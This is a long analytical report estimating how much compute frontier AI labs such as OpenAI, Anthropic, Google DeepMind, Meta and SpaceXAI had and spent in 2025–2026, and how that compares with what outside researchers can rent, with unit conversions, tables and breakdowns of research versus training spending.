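# How AI Labs' Research Compute Compares With the Compute Outsiders Can Buy

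## What is being compared, and in what units

Computing power, or compute, is one of the main inputs to artificial intelligence, and it comes from specialized chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The developers with the most compute are called frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The labs use part of their compute for inference, which means running finished models for customers or their own staff. The rest is R&D compute, which covers everything from small experiments to the final training run of a new model. Researchers outside these companies rent chips by the hour, apply for time on public supercomputers or compete for places in government programs.

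This report compares how much compute a lab could give one project or AI system with how much an outsider could get. An internal grant is the share of a lab's R&D compute that it assigns to one team, person or AI system. An outside buyer is any person or organization outside the frontier labs that has to obtain compute, such as a physics department, a startup or a ministry.

This comparison matters more than it did a few years ago because labs can now grant compute to AI agents, programs built on language models that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents run experiments inside the labs, and OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, though the same newsletter says frontier models cannot yet automate AI research outright. An agent given part of a lab's research fleet may direct more compute than it, or the people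 who use it through a subscription, could ever buy. If that gap is wide, the limits a lab sets inside its own clusters matter more than the checks cloud companies run on their customers. If it is narrow, the two matter about equally, because anyone with a large enough credit line could match the lab's grant.

### Chips and H100-equivalents

The usual unit of comparison is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) for data centers that Nvidia released in 2022. Operators typically mount eight H100s in a server and connect many servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. But the labs use a mixture of hardware, including Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips, and Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation. Because these chips differ in capability, simply adding up chip counts would be misleading.

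Analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI, the research organization with the most detailed public estimates of the labs' chip fleets, divides a chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. By the definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Amazon's Trainium2, rated at 1,299 trillion, is worth 0.66 H100e, and Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, is worth 2.53. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at Project Rainier, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic, come to about 470,000 H100e.

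"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits to store each number. As Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains, formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and computation, and AI developers have been moving toward fewer bits. Nvidia's product page rates the H100 at 3,958 teraFLOP per second in 8-bit, exactly double the 1,979 given above, because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. The University of Tübingen's documentation for its machine-learning cluster warns users to halve such figures when they don't use sparsity. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, a table from an industry research firm, also lists 1,979. Dividing one chip's sparse rating by another's ordinary rating gives a ratio that is off by a factor of two.

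### Watts, hours and dollars

Labs seldom publish chip counts. They are more likely to disclose electrical power, and reporters are more likely to find out what they spend, so most estimates start from gigawatts or dollars and work back to the number of chips.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. Including its share of the server's processors, memory and fans brings that to 1,275 watts. Epoch AI adds about 14% for the remaining computing equipment, with a plausible range of 0% to 35%, which gives roughly 1,450 watts of IT power. Because of cooling and electrical losses, the whole facility draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. A gigawatt therefore powers about 1.4 million H100s if it covers only the chips, 690,000 if it means IT power, and 400,000 to 630,000 if it means facility power. OpenAI's disclosures don't specify which they mean. Epoch AI puts the probability that they mean IT power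 at 90%, partly because the facility reading would reduce its estimate of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 from 1.74 million H100e to just over a million.

The type of chip matters nearly as much as the type of gigawatt:

| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | 688 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | 754 |
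| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | 1,210 |

Those wattages come from Epoch AI, and the one for Trainium2 is an estimate because Amazon has not published an official range. A grant of 10,000 H100e would need 14.5 megawatts of IT power if the lab supplied H100s and 8.3 megawatts if it supplied GB200s.

Dollars enter through the GPU-hour, which is one chip in use or on rent for one hour and is the unit in which cloud companies quote prices. A year has 8,760 hours. An H100 rented all year at $2.74 an hour therefore costs 8,760 × $2.74, or about $24,000. Running the sum backwards turns a budget into a fleet:

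H100e = annual spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760)

At $2.74 per H100-hour, a billion dollars a year keeps about 42,000 H100s running, but prices vary widely with contract length. SemiAnalysis surveys from August 2025, which Epoch AI uses to estimate Meta's rented capacity, put a three-year rental at $1.30 per H100-hour, so the same billion would cover 88,000. Google mostly runs its own chips and pays no cloud company a margin, so it probably gets an H100e-hour for under a dollar, and a billion dollars would cover more than 114,000 H100e. An internal grant and an outside purchase at the same price can therefore differ by nearly a factor of three in compute, so it is safer to compare them in chips before comparing them in dollars.

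For OpenAI, the estimate from spending is within 6% of the estimate from power at the end of 2025, but about 30% higher a year earlier. The two measures are harder to reconcile for Anthropic. It had around 75% of OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to an OpenAI memo to investors, but spent only 42% as much on cloud compute over the year. Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, its chips may be cheaper or less power-efficient, or the two companies' accounts may differ. The memo's figure is also a competitor's guess. It seems fair to assume an error of about a factor of 1.3 for any single conversion, and more where the chip mix is unknown.

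### Stock and flow

H100e and gigawatts measure a stock, the capacity in place at one moment, while GPU-hours and annual spending measure a flow, the total over a period. A grant has to be described with both. Ten thousand H100s for three months come to 21.9 million GPU-hours, or about $60 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and so do 2,500 H100s for a year. But a team with the larger block can finish in three months a job that would take the smaller block a year, which leaves nine months to act on the result.

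When a fleet grows quickly, a yearly spending total understates its size at the end of the year. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2024 total by Epoch AI's price for that year, $1.95 per H100e-hour, gives 146,000 H100e, which is roughly the average over the year. By December, however, Anthropic was spending at a rate of perhaps $3.6 billion a year, which gives 209,000 H100e at the same price. Comparing a lab's December fleet with an outsider's annual budget is therefore misleading unless one of them is converted.

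The same distinction between flow and stock helps explain two growth rates that seem to conflict, though they also cover different years. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that total available capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. In 2025 alone, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock tripled while new installations grew 2.7×. If operators retired little, chips installed in 2024 and 2025 made up around nine-tenths of all capacity at the end of 2025, so any older AI chips outsiders could have fallen back on would not have added much to the total.

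### Owned, used, promised and running

The compute a lab owns can differ greatly from the compute it uses. Cloud partners own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a ranking by ownership would show Anthropic with almost none. By contrast, about half of Google's machine-learning compute in 2025 went to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers, including Anthropic.

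An internal grant can only draw on chips that the lab can redirect. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centers, and the lab may be unable to switch that capacity to research. Epoch AI says that including or excluding this capacity changes the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by roughly 10 to 25%. Epoch's figures for "use" count all chips available to the lab. Some of these will be idle at any given time, and nobody outside the lab knows how many.

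Announced deals and chip sales can also overstate how much compute is running. Meta's 2025 contract with CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, was worth $14.2 billion through 2031, or about $2.3 billion a year. From CoreWeave's accounts for the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI infers that Meta was then paying at most $800 million a year, about a third of the full rate. Chips that have shipped may also not be installed yet. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between a chipmaker booking a sale and the chip going live, and it counts only about 70% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 as running. The evidence for the lag is thin. CoreWeave once cited about three months for installation and later cut that to weeks, while overheating racks delayed many GB200 deployments for months in early 2025.

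World totals usually count chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, gives a total of more than 15 million H100e, but noticeably fewer would have been switched on at the time.

### What an 8-bit rating leaves out

H100e is popular because analysts can calculate it from every chip's specification sheet. Measured performance would be a better basis for comparison, but it depends on the model, the software and how the cluster is set up, and the labs don't publish it.

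The H100e measure's biggest omission is memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has six memory stacks to the H100's five, and its memory is more advanced, which makes it better at inference, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Renters evidently value the difference, since the SemiAnalysis surveys put a three-year H200 rental at $1.60 an hour, against $1.30 for the H100.

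A chip can only calculate as fast as data reaches it. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* describes this with a roofline model, in which a task's speed is capped by either the chip's arithmetic or its memory bandwidth, whichever limit it reaches first. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second but fetch only 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a task that performs fewer than about 590 operations on each byte it fetches will leave part of the chip idle. When a language model runs, the chip first reads the prompt, a phase called prefill, and arithmetic is the limit. It then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, a phase called decode, and memory bandwidth matters far more. *An Investigation of FP8 Across Accelerators for LLM Inference* (2025) timed the H100 against Intel's Gaudi 2 in both phases. The H100 was 50% faster in prefill.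 In decode, the Gaudi 2 was faster on short sequences and the H100 was faster on longer ones because of its higher memory bandwidth, so no single ratio between the two chips would have predicted all the results.

The count also leaves out the connections between chips. According to the SemiAnalysis table, an H100 exchanges data with the seven others in its server at 450 gigabytes per second, but with the rest of the cluster at 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second. A thousand H100s spread across a hundred providers still count as 1,000 H100e, though nobody could train a large model on them the way they could on a single cluster. The count also misses differences in how identical chips are configured. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of data centers that get much more work out of the same GPUs by assigning some to memory-heavy work and others to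 arithmetic-heavy work.

These errors don't all cancel. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× over one recent year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. Li measures capacity with an index that accounts for memory and inter-chip communication. The gap suggests that H100e increasingly undercounts new chips for running agents. If the labs usually hold the newest hardware, a comparison in H100e somewhat understates their lead over outsiders. The distortion is probably smaller for training runs and other arithmetic-heavy work.

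### Supercomputer exaflops

National supercomputers are among the main places where an outsider can get compute, and their operators normally advertise them in exaflops (a million teraFLOP per second) at 64-bit precision, the format that climate models and physics simulations need. AI companies use the same word for 8-bit or 16-bit speeds. The difference is enormous on identical hardware:

| Number format | One H100 (teraFLOP per second) | 10,000 H100s (exaflops) |
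|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 0.67 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 9.9 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 19.8 |
| 8-bit, assuming sparsity | 3,958 | 39.6 |

Matching a supercomputer rated at one exaflop in 64-bit arithmetic would take about 15,000 H100s. One "AI exaflop" at 8 bits takes about 500, or 250 if the seller assumes sparsity. A reader who treated the two units as equal would underestimate the supercomputer by a factor of 30 or more.

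Multiplying every 64-bit figure by 30 won't fix this, because 30 is the H100's ratio and other chips have different ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)*, a study of large AI clusters, compares machines at 16 bits, which is closer to how AI developers work, but its figures still need converting before they can be compared with H100e figures. The reliable method is to count the chips of each type in a machine and look up each type's 8-bit rating without sparsity.

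## How much computing power the leading AI developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute each of the five labs had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. These are the most careful public estimates, and the table shows the figures from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number.

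| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip holdings and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo to investors |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip holdings and a guess at the lab's share |
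| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about two data center sites |

The order at the top is uncertain because DeepMind's range extends well above and well below OpenAI's median. OpenAI was almost certainly ahead of Anthropic, and SpaceXAI was probably last. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still dated these estimates 9 September, so there is no newer set. They describe the labs' fleets a year ago, and the labs have spent heavily since.

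### OpenAI: two routes to the same fleet

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI first adjusts the latest figure for possible errors. OpenAI seems to have rounded to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so the true number could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower. There is also a 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power, and some chance that its own count was wrong, more likely too low than too high. The adjusted median is 1,950 megawatts of IT power, with a range of 1,441 to 2,291.

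Epoch AI next estimates which chips were drawing that power. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on multi-year contracts, so the chips it adds one year are still there the next. It also relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia through 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that each year's new megawatts went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at about that time, allowing for an installation delay. For example, if Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each, H100s would account for 60% of the power sold, so 60% of OpenAI's new megawatts would go to H100s.

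Dividing each chip type's megawatts by the power one chip needs gives the number of chips. Epoch AI uses server power of 812.5 watts for an A100, 1,275 for an H100, 1,833 for a GB200 and 1,944 for a GB300 (a later Blackwell chip), then adds the 14% for other computing equipment. Multiplying each count by the chip's H100e rating and summing gives 1.74 million H100e.

A simple calculation roughly reproduces this estimate. By the end of 2025, the mix had about 1.48 Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) for every Blackwell chip. A combination of 1.48 H100s and one GB200 draws about 4,240 watts and provides 4.01 H100e, or 945 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e. The full model's estimate is about 5% lower, mainly because it includes A100s, which provide less computing power per watt.

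The same method gives about 103,000 H100e for the end of 2023. OpenAI's power therefore grew 9.5 times in two years, while its compute grew about 17 times because newer chips do more computation per watt. The 2023 figure is much less certain than the later one, since a 50-megawatt rounding error is a quarter of 0.2 gigawatts but less than 3% of 1.9 gigawatts.

Epoch AI also estimates the fleet's size from OpenAI's cloud bills, which were reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, it reached about $10 billion a year by the end of 2024 and about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Epoch AI then uses the price of an H100e-hour to convert each year-end rate into a number of H100e.

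| Date | Estimate from power (H100e) | Estimate from cloud spending (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The two estimates share few inputs, so their agreement for 2025 is reassuring. The gap for 2024 is probably due to price. Assuming steady growth, the spending estimates imply that OpenAI paid around $2.30 per H100e-hour at the end of 2024 and $1.70 a year later. The power estimate for 2024 would be right only if OpenAI paid about $3.00. One-year H100 rentals cost that much in 2023 but fell to the low $2s during 2024. OpenAI may still have been paying 2023 prices under older contracts, or its bill may have included storage and other services. Rounding could also explain a little of the gap, since a true figure of 0.65 gigawatts would raise the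 power estimate by about 8%.

Epoch AI relies on the power figures because OpenAI gave them for specific dates, whereas the spending method requires guessing both the price and the shape of the growth curve. That seems like the right choice, though I would not be surprised if the 2024 estimate proved too low by a quarter.

Two other documents are consistent with the estimate for 2025. Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" whose cloud purchases contributed meaningfully to Nvidia's revenue. OpenAI describes itself in those words, and 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by then. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which leaked to the press, show $34 billion of costs, with close to half going to Microsoft. The Microsoft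 share is about the size of the reported cloud bill, though some of that money may have paid for other things, and OpenAI also rented computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave.

### Anthropic: a rival's estimate and one visible campus

The estimate for Anthropic starts from OpenAI's memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had a reason to understate this figure because it was promoting its own compute advantage (taekim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Epoch AI allows for this with a wide range of about 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

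Converting power to chips is harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic uses three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium2, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Epoch AI assumes that Trainium2 used 52% of the power and provided 754 H100e per megawatt, while the other chips averaged 977. Together they average about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives 1.19 million H100e for 1,377 megawatts. Raising Trainium2's assumed share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.30 million to 1.11 million.

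Anthropic had at least 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, the amount then running at Project Rainier. At least one industry analyst also assigns it an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e, though the evidence for this is weaker. The two sites would give Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rents elsewhere. This is consistent with Amazon's disclosures. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, drawing about 1.2 gigawatts, and Anthropic would have been using a little over half of them.

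Anthropic's spending suggests a smaller fleet than the memo does, and its filing to go public, which appeared after Epoch AI built its model, allows a more precise comparison. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, takes from the filing a compute and infrastructure expense of $4.38 billion for the first nine months of 2025. If the press figure of $6.8 billion for the full year is right, Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the last quarter. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that $5.6 billion of that fell in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first.

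At the turn of the year, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $11 billion a year. To run 1.19 million H100e on that budget, it would have had to pay only about $1.10 per H100e-hour. At $1.30, the price of a three-year H100 rental in August 2025, the budget would cover about a million H100e. At the $1.70 that OpenAI's figures imply, it would cover about 760,000. Trainium chips and TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, so $1.10 is possible, but the lower half of the range looks more likely.

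### Google DeepMind and Meta: known fleets, unknown shares

Unlike with Anthropic, analysts have a fair idea of how many chips Google and Meta each own, but very little idea of how many go to each company's AI lab.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, 3.73 million in TPUs and 1.23 million in Nvidia chips, and that 3.42 million of the total were running. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported an even split between the cloud business and Google's own uses, but didn't specify whether it was measuring chips, power or dollars. DeepMind's work uses part of both halves, because the cloud business also runs Gemini, DeepMind's family of models, for corporate customers. Epoch AI assumes that this work used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the running fleet, which is 1.58 million H100e.

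Both percentages are largely guesswork. The argument for a cloud share below half is that Google sold fewer AI services to businesses than Anthropic did, and Anthropic probably used less than a million H100e to serve all its customers. The argument for a high share of the internal half is based partly on "Alphabet-level activities", a line in Alphabet's accounts that mainly covers shared AI research and totaled $16.76 billion in 2025. OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development that year, but DeepMind pays much less per chip-hour. However, the Alphabet line also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it paid for compute.

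SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training work alone took about 40% of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with Alphabet's statement that about half goes to its cloud business. Training isn't part of that half, so only about 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, advertising, search, maps and everything else Google runs on AI chips. One of the two figures is probably wrong, or they measure different things.

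Meta owned about 2.31 million H100e, of which perhaps 1.72 million were running. Its AI developers mainly compete for these chips with recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta Superintelligence Labs gets 52% of the running chips, with a range of 33% to 81% that Epoch calls "vibe-sy". Epoch adds about 91,000 H100e of rented capacity to the lab's share.

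There is little evidence on how Meta divides its AI computing power between recommender systems and its AI lab. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but capital spending includes much besides AI chips. If 70% of the total went to AI, recommender systems could have taken as little as 30% of the AI portion. Commentators on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommender systems used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Later that year Meta hired heavily for its new lab, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the lab's researchers "industry-leading levels of compute", so the lab's share may have grown by December.

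The figures are also uncertain because neither company clearly separates frontier AI from its other work. DeepMind's research, for example, may improve Google's advertising as well as its language models, so even full internal accounts might not show whether the true figure for DeepMind is 1.3 million or 1.8 million.

### SpaceXAI: counting buildings

The estimate for SpaceXAI is the least uncertain because nearly all its compute sat at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceX has described publicly. Colossus 1 had 200,000 Hopper and 30,000 Blackwell chips, or about 276,000 H100e. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s, or about 278,000 H100e. Epoch AI adds roughly 61,000 H100e for smaller sites and rented capacity, for a total of about 615,000.

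The start date of the second phase of Colossus 2 is uncertain. Epoch AI's satellite-based model still doesn't include it in January 2026, and SpaceX hasn't given an exact date. Epoch AI's methodology page gives a one-in-three chance that part of it was running by New Year. The page's median estimate is 635,000 H100e, about 3% above the other published figure, with a range of 587,000 to 787,000.

### Whose compute is it when a cloud company runs the model?

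It is debatable whether the labs' totals should include the chips on which Microsoft, Amazon and Google run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. These chips earn the labs money, which is a reason to include them, but the labs may be unable to move them to research.

OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for cloud partners' sales of their models, and Epoch AI follows each lab's accounting. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its 20% share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales and didn't pay for the chips used to serve those customers, so the estimate of 1.74 million probably excludes them. OpenAI stopped receiving any of that revenue after a renegotiation in April 2026. Anthropic records all the revenue from its partners' sales, pays for the compute and treats the partners' cut as an expense, so its estimate of 1.19 million includes the chips used for those sales.

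It is unclear how much compute cloud partners add to the labs' totals. In May 2026 Epoch AI thought that Microsoft's capacity might add around 25% to OpenAI's total, with 50% as an upper limit, but by September it was treating 25% as a high estimate. For Anthropic, the calculation starts from the $360 million it reportedly paid cloud partners as their share of revenue in 2025. If they kept 20 to 40% of each sale, they sold between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion of Anthropic's services. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of the revenue from running Anthropic's models. That corresponds to about 10% of Anthropic's compute, because research took most of the rest. OpenAI has suggested that the share was larger by early 2026, estimating that its own accounting rules would have cut Anthropic's annualized revenue of $30 billion by $8 billion.

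The narrower count is the right one for an internal grant. On that basis, OpenAI's figure can stay at 1.74 million, but Anthropic's should fall by about a tenth, to 1.07 million. This raises the ratio of OpenAI's figure to Anthropic's from about 1.5 to 1.6. Counting every chip that runs either lab's models would put OpenAI as high as 2.18 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million, a ratio of up to 1.8.

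### The labs' share of the world's compute

Chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 31% of all the chips sold, 38% of the larger running total and 51% of the smaller one. The 51% is a little too high because a longer delay would also reduce the number of chips running at Google and Meta. Applying a two-quarter delay to their fleets as well lowers the five labs' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of the smaller running total of 12 million. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half.

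OpenAI had between 11 and 15% of the total computing power in operation, and OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had between 22 and 30%. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's AI chips, but their AI labs used only about half of the computing power running in their parent companies' data centers.

More than half of the world's AI compute was therefore outside the frontier labs, though it was not necessarily available to rent. This share included chips that Google and Meta kept for advertising and other products, as well as chips used by smaller AI developers, cloud customers running open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and companies working on images, audio, biology or robotics.

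### What the labs are spending in 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 bill. OpenAI hasn't published its actual spending, but its financial results give an upper limit. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so adjusted costs were about $21 billion. Spending $50 billion in a year would average $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 60% of those costs, so the plan looks consistent with the accounts.

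Anthropic's spending is better documented because of the share sale. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending four times as much on compute as nine months earlier.

| Period | Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.4 billion (implied) |
| January–March 2026 | about $3.3 billion (implied) |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion |

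In the latest quarter, Anthropic was spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Compute made up more than half of the $17.5 billion in operating expenses that Nolan (2026) reports for the quarter in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Part of that increase went to higher prices rather than more chips. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss for the quarter partly on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. About half of its compute bill was therefore at premium prices. Rental prices had also risen by around 30% in the first months of 2026, so dividing the $40 billion by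 the lower rates of 2025 would overestimate the size of the fleet.

A price of $1.50 to $2.50 per H100e-hour allows for both effects. At that price, Anthropic's third-quarter spending would have paid for an average of 1.8 to 3.0 million H100e, up from about 1.2 million or less at the end of 2025. OpenAI's $50 billion would cover an average of 2.3 to 3.8 million H100e over 2026, and more than that by December if its fleet is still growing. These conversions are rough, and the expense may include items other than chip rental.

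The two companies have promised far larger sums for later years. OpenAI's long-run compute target rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Anthropic's commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, reached about $895 billion in its amended filing. Some of its contracts run for as long as 20 years. Spread evenly over that period, the total would be about $45 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic already spends, but many of the contracts are shorter and the early years will cost more.

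The three labs inside larger companies publish nothing comparable, because most of their chips belong to the parent company and appear in its accounts as capital spending and depreciation. Outsiders can at least track SpaceXAI's chips by site. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026, after SpaceX had rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. That was nearly twice as many as at the end of 2025, but SpaceX agreed to rent about another 280,000 H100e to Google from October.

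## How much of it goes to research and experiments

A lab uses its chips to run finished models, to do the final training runs for the models it releases, and to do all the work that leads up to those runs. Experimental compute is the compute used for this preparatory work. It includes small trials of new ideas, "derisking" runs that test whether an idea still works at scale, generating synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from), and training whole models that the lab never releases. R&D compute is experimental compute plus the compute used for final training runs.

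Some experiments take little compute and others need thousands of chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 improvements to pre-training (the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text) that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates how much computation the developers used and how powerful their hardware was. Among the improvements that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year. If that continues, a research team with a fixed compute allocation will be able to test fewer such ideas each year.

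### OpenAI's budget in 2024

The most detailed breakdown for any frontier lab covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI built it from press reports of documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training models and $1.8 billion on inference, and it recorded another $1 billion as "research compute amortization". Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years' accounts, so the $1 billion was probably only one year's share of a larger cost. Epoch AI doubled the figure to $2 billion, guessing that OpenAI had spread the cost over two years. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of R&D compute, out of $6.8 billion in total.

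R&D was $4 billion, or 69% of the total, if OpenAI didn't spread the cost at all, and $7 billion, or 80%, if it spread the cost over four years. So this assumption changes the total more than R&D's share of it. The documents also included projections for the last quarter of the year, and they presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

To estimate how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI listed the main models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The list starts in the second quarter because a lab pays for training some months before a release. The largest model on the list was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it than about the amount of computation, so it estimated the cost by multiplying ranges for the number of H100s (40,000 to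 100,000), the length of training (90 to 165 days), and the price per chip-hour ($1.50 to $3). The geometric means of these ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days, and $2.12 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of about $390 million.

For the other models Epoch AI worked from the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the formula for the conversion:

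cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. That much compute would cost between $22 million and $112 million at $2 an hour per H100, given the chip's peak 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP per second and 25% utilization (the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice). The ranges for some other models are far wider, and the one for Sora Turbo, a video model, spans a factor of a hundred.

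Epoch AI estimates that final runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 probably makes up most of that total, so the result depends heavily on one cluster that outsiders have had to study partly by satellite. If every GPT-4.5 input were at the top of its range, that run would have cost $1.2 billion and final runs would have been about a quarter of R&D compute spending, so it still seems safe to conclude that most of the spending went elsewhere. On the central figures, OpenAI spent 26% of its 2024 compute money on inference, 7% on final runs and 66% on everything else.

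Those are yearly averages, and a big run can take a much larger share of the chips while it lasts. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 384,000 a year later, so it had perhaps 200,000 in mid-2024. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's training run lasted from about May to September that year, and the run could have used between a fifth and half of those chips. A team hoping for a large grant that summer would have had far fewer chips available than the annual split suggests.

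### MiniMax and Z.ai

Data from one company in one year is limited evidence. Denain and Wu repeated the analysis for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, using the R&D compute spending the companies disclosed in their filings when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
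| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The spending totals here are much more certain than OpenAI's because they come from the companies' own filings, but the cost of the final runs is still an estimate. Denain and Wu ran 50,000 simulations, varying the utilization rate, the price and, where a company hadn't published enough detail, the operation count. In each simulation they used the same price and utilization rate for every model, so errors in those inputs don't average out across models.

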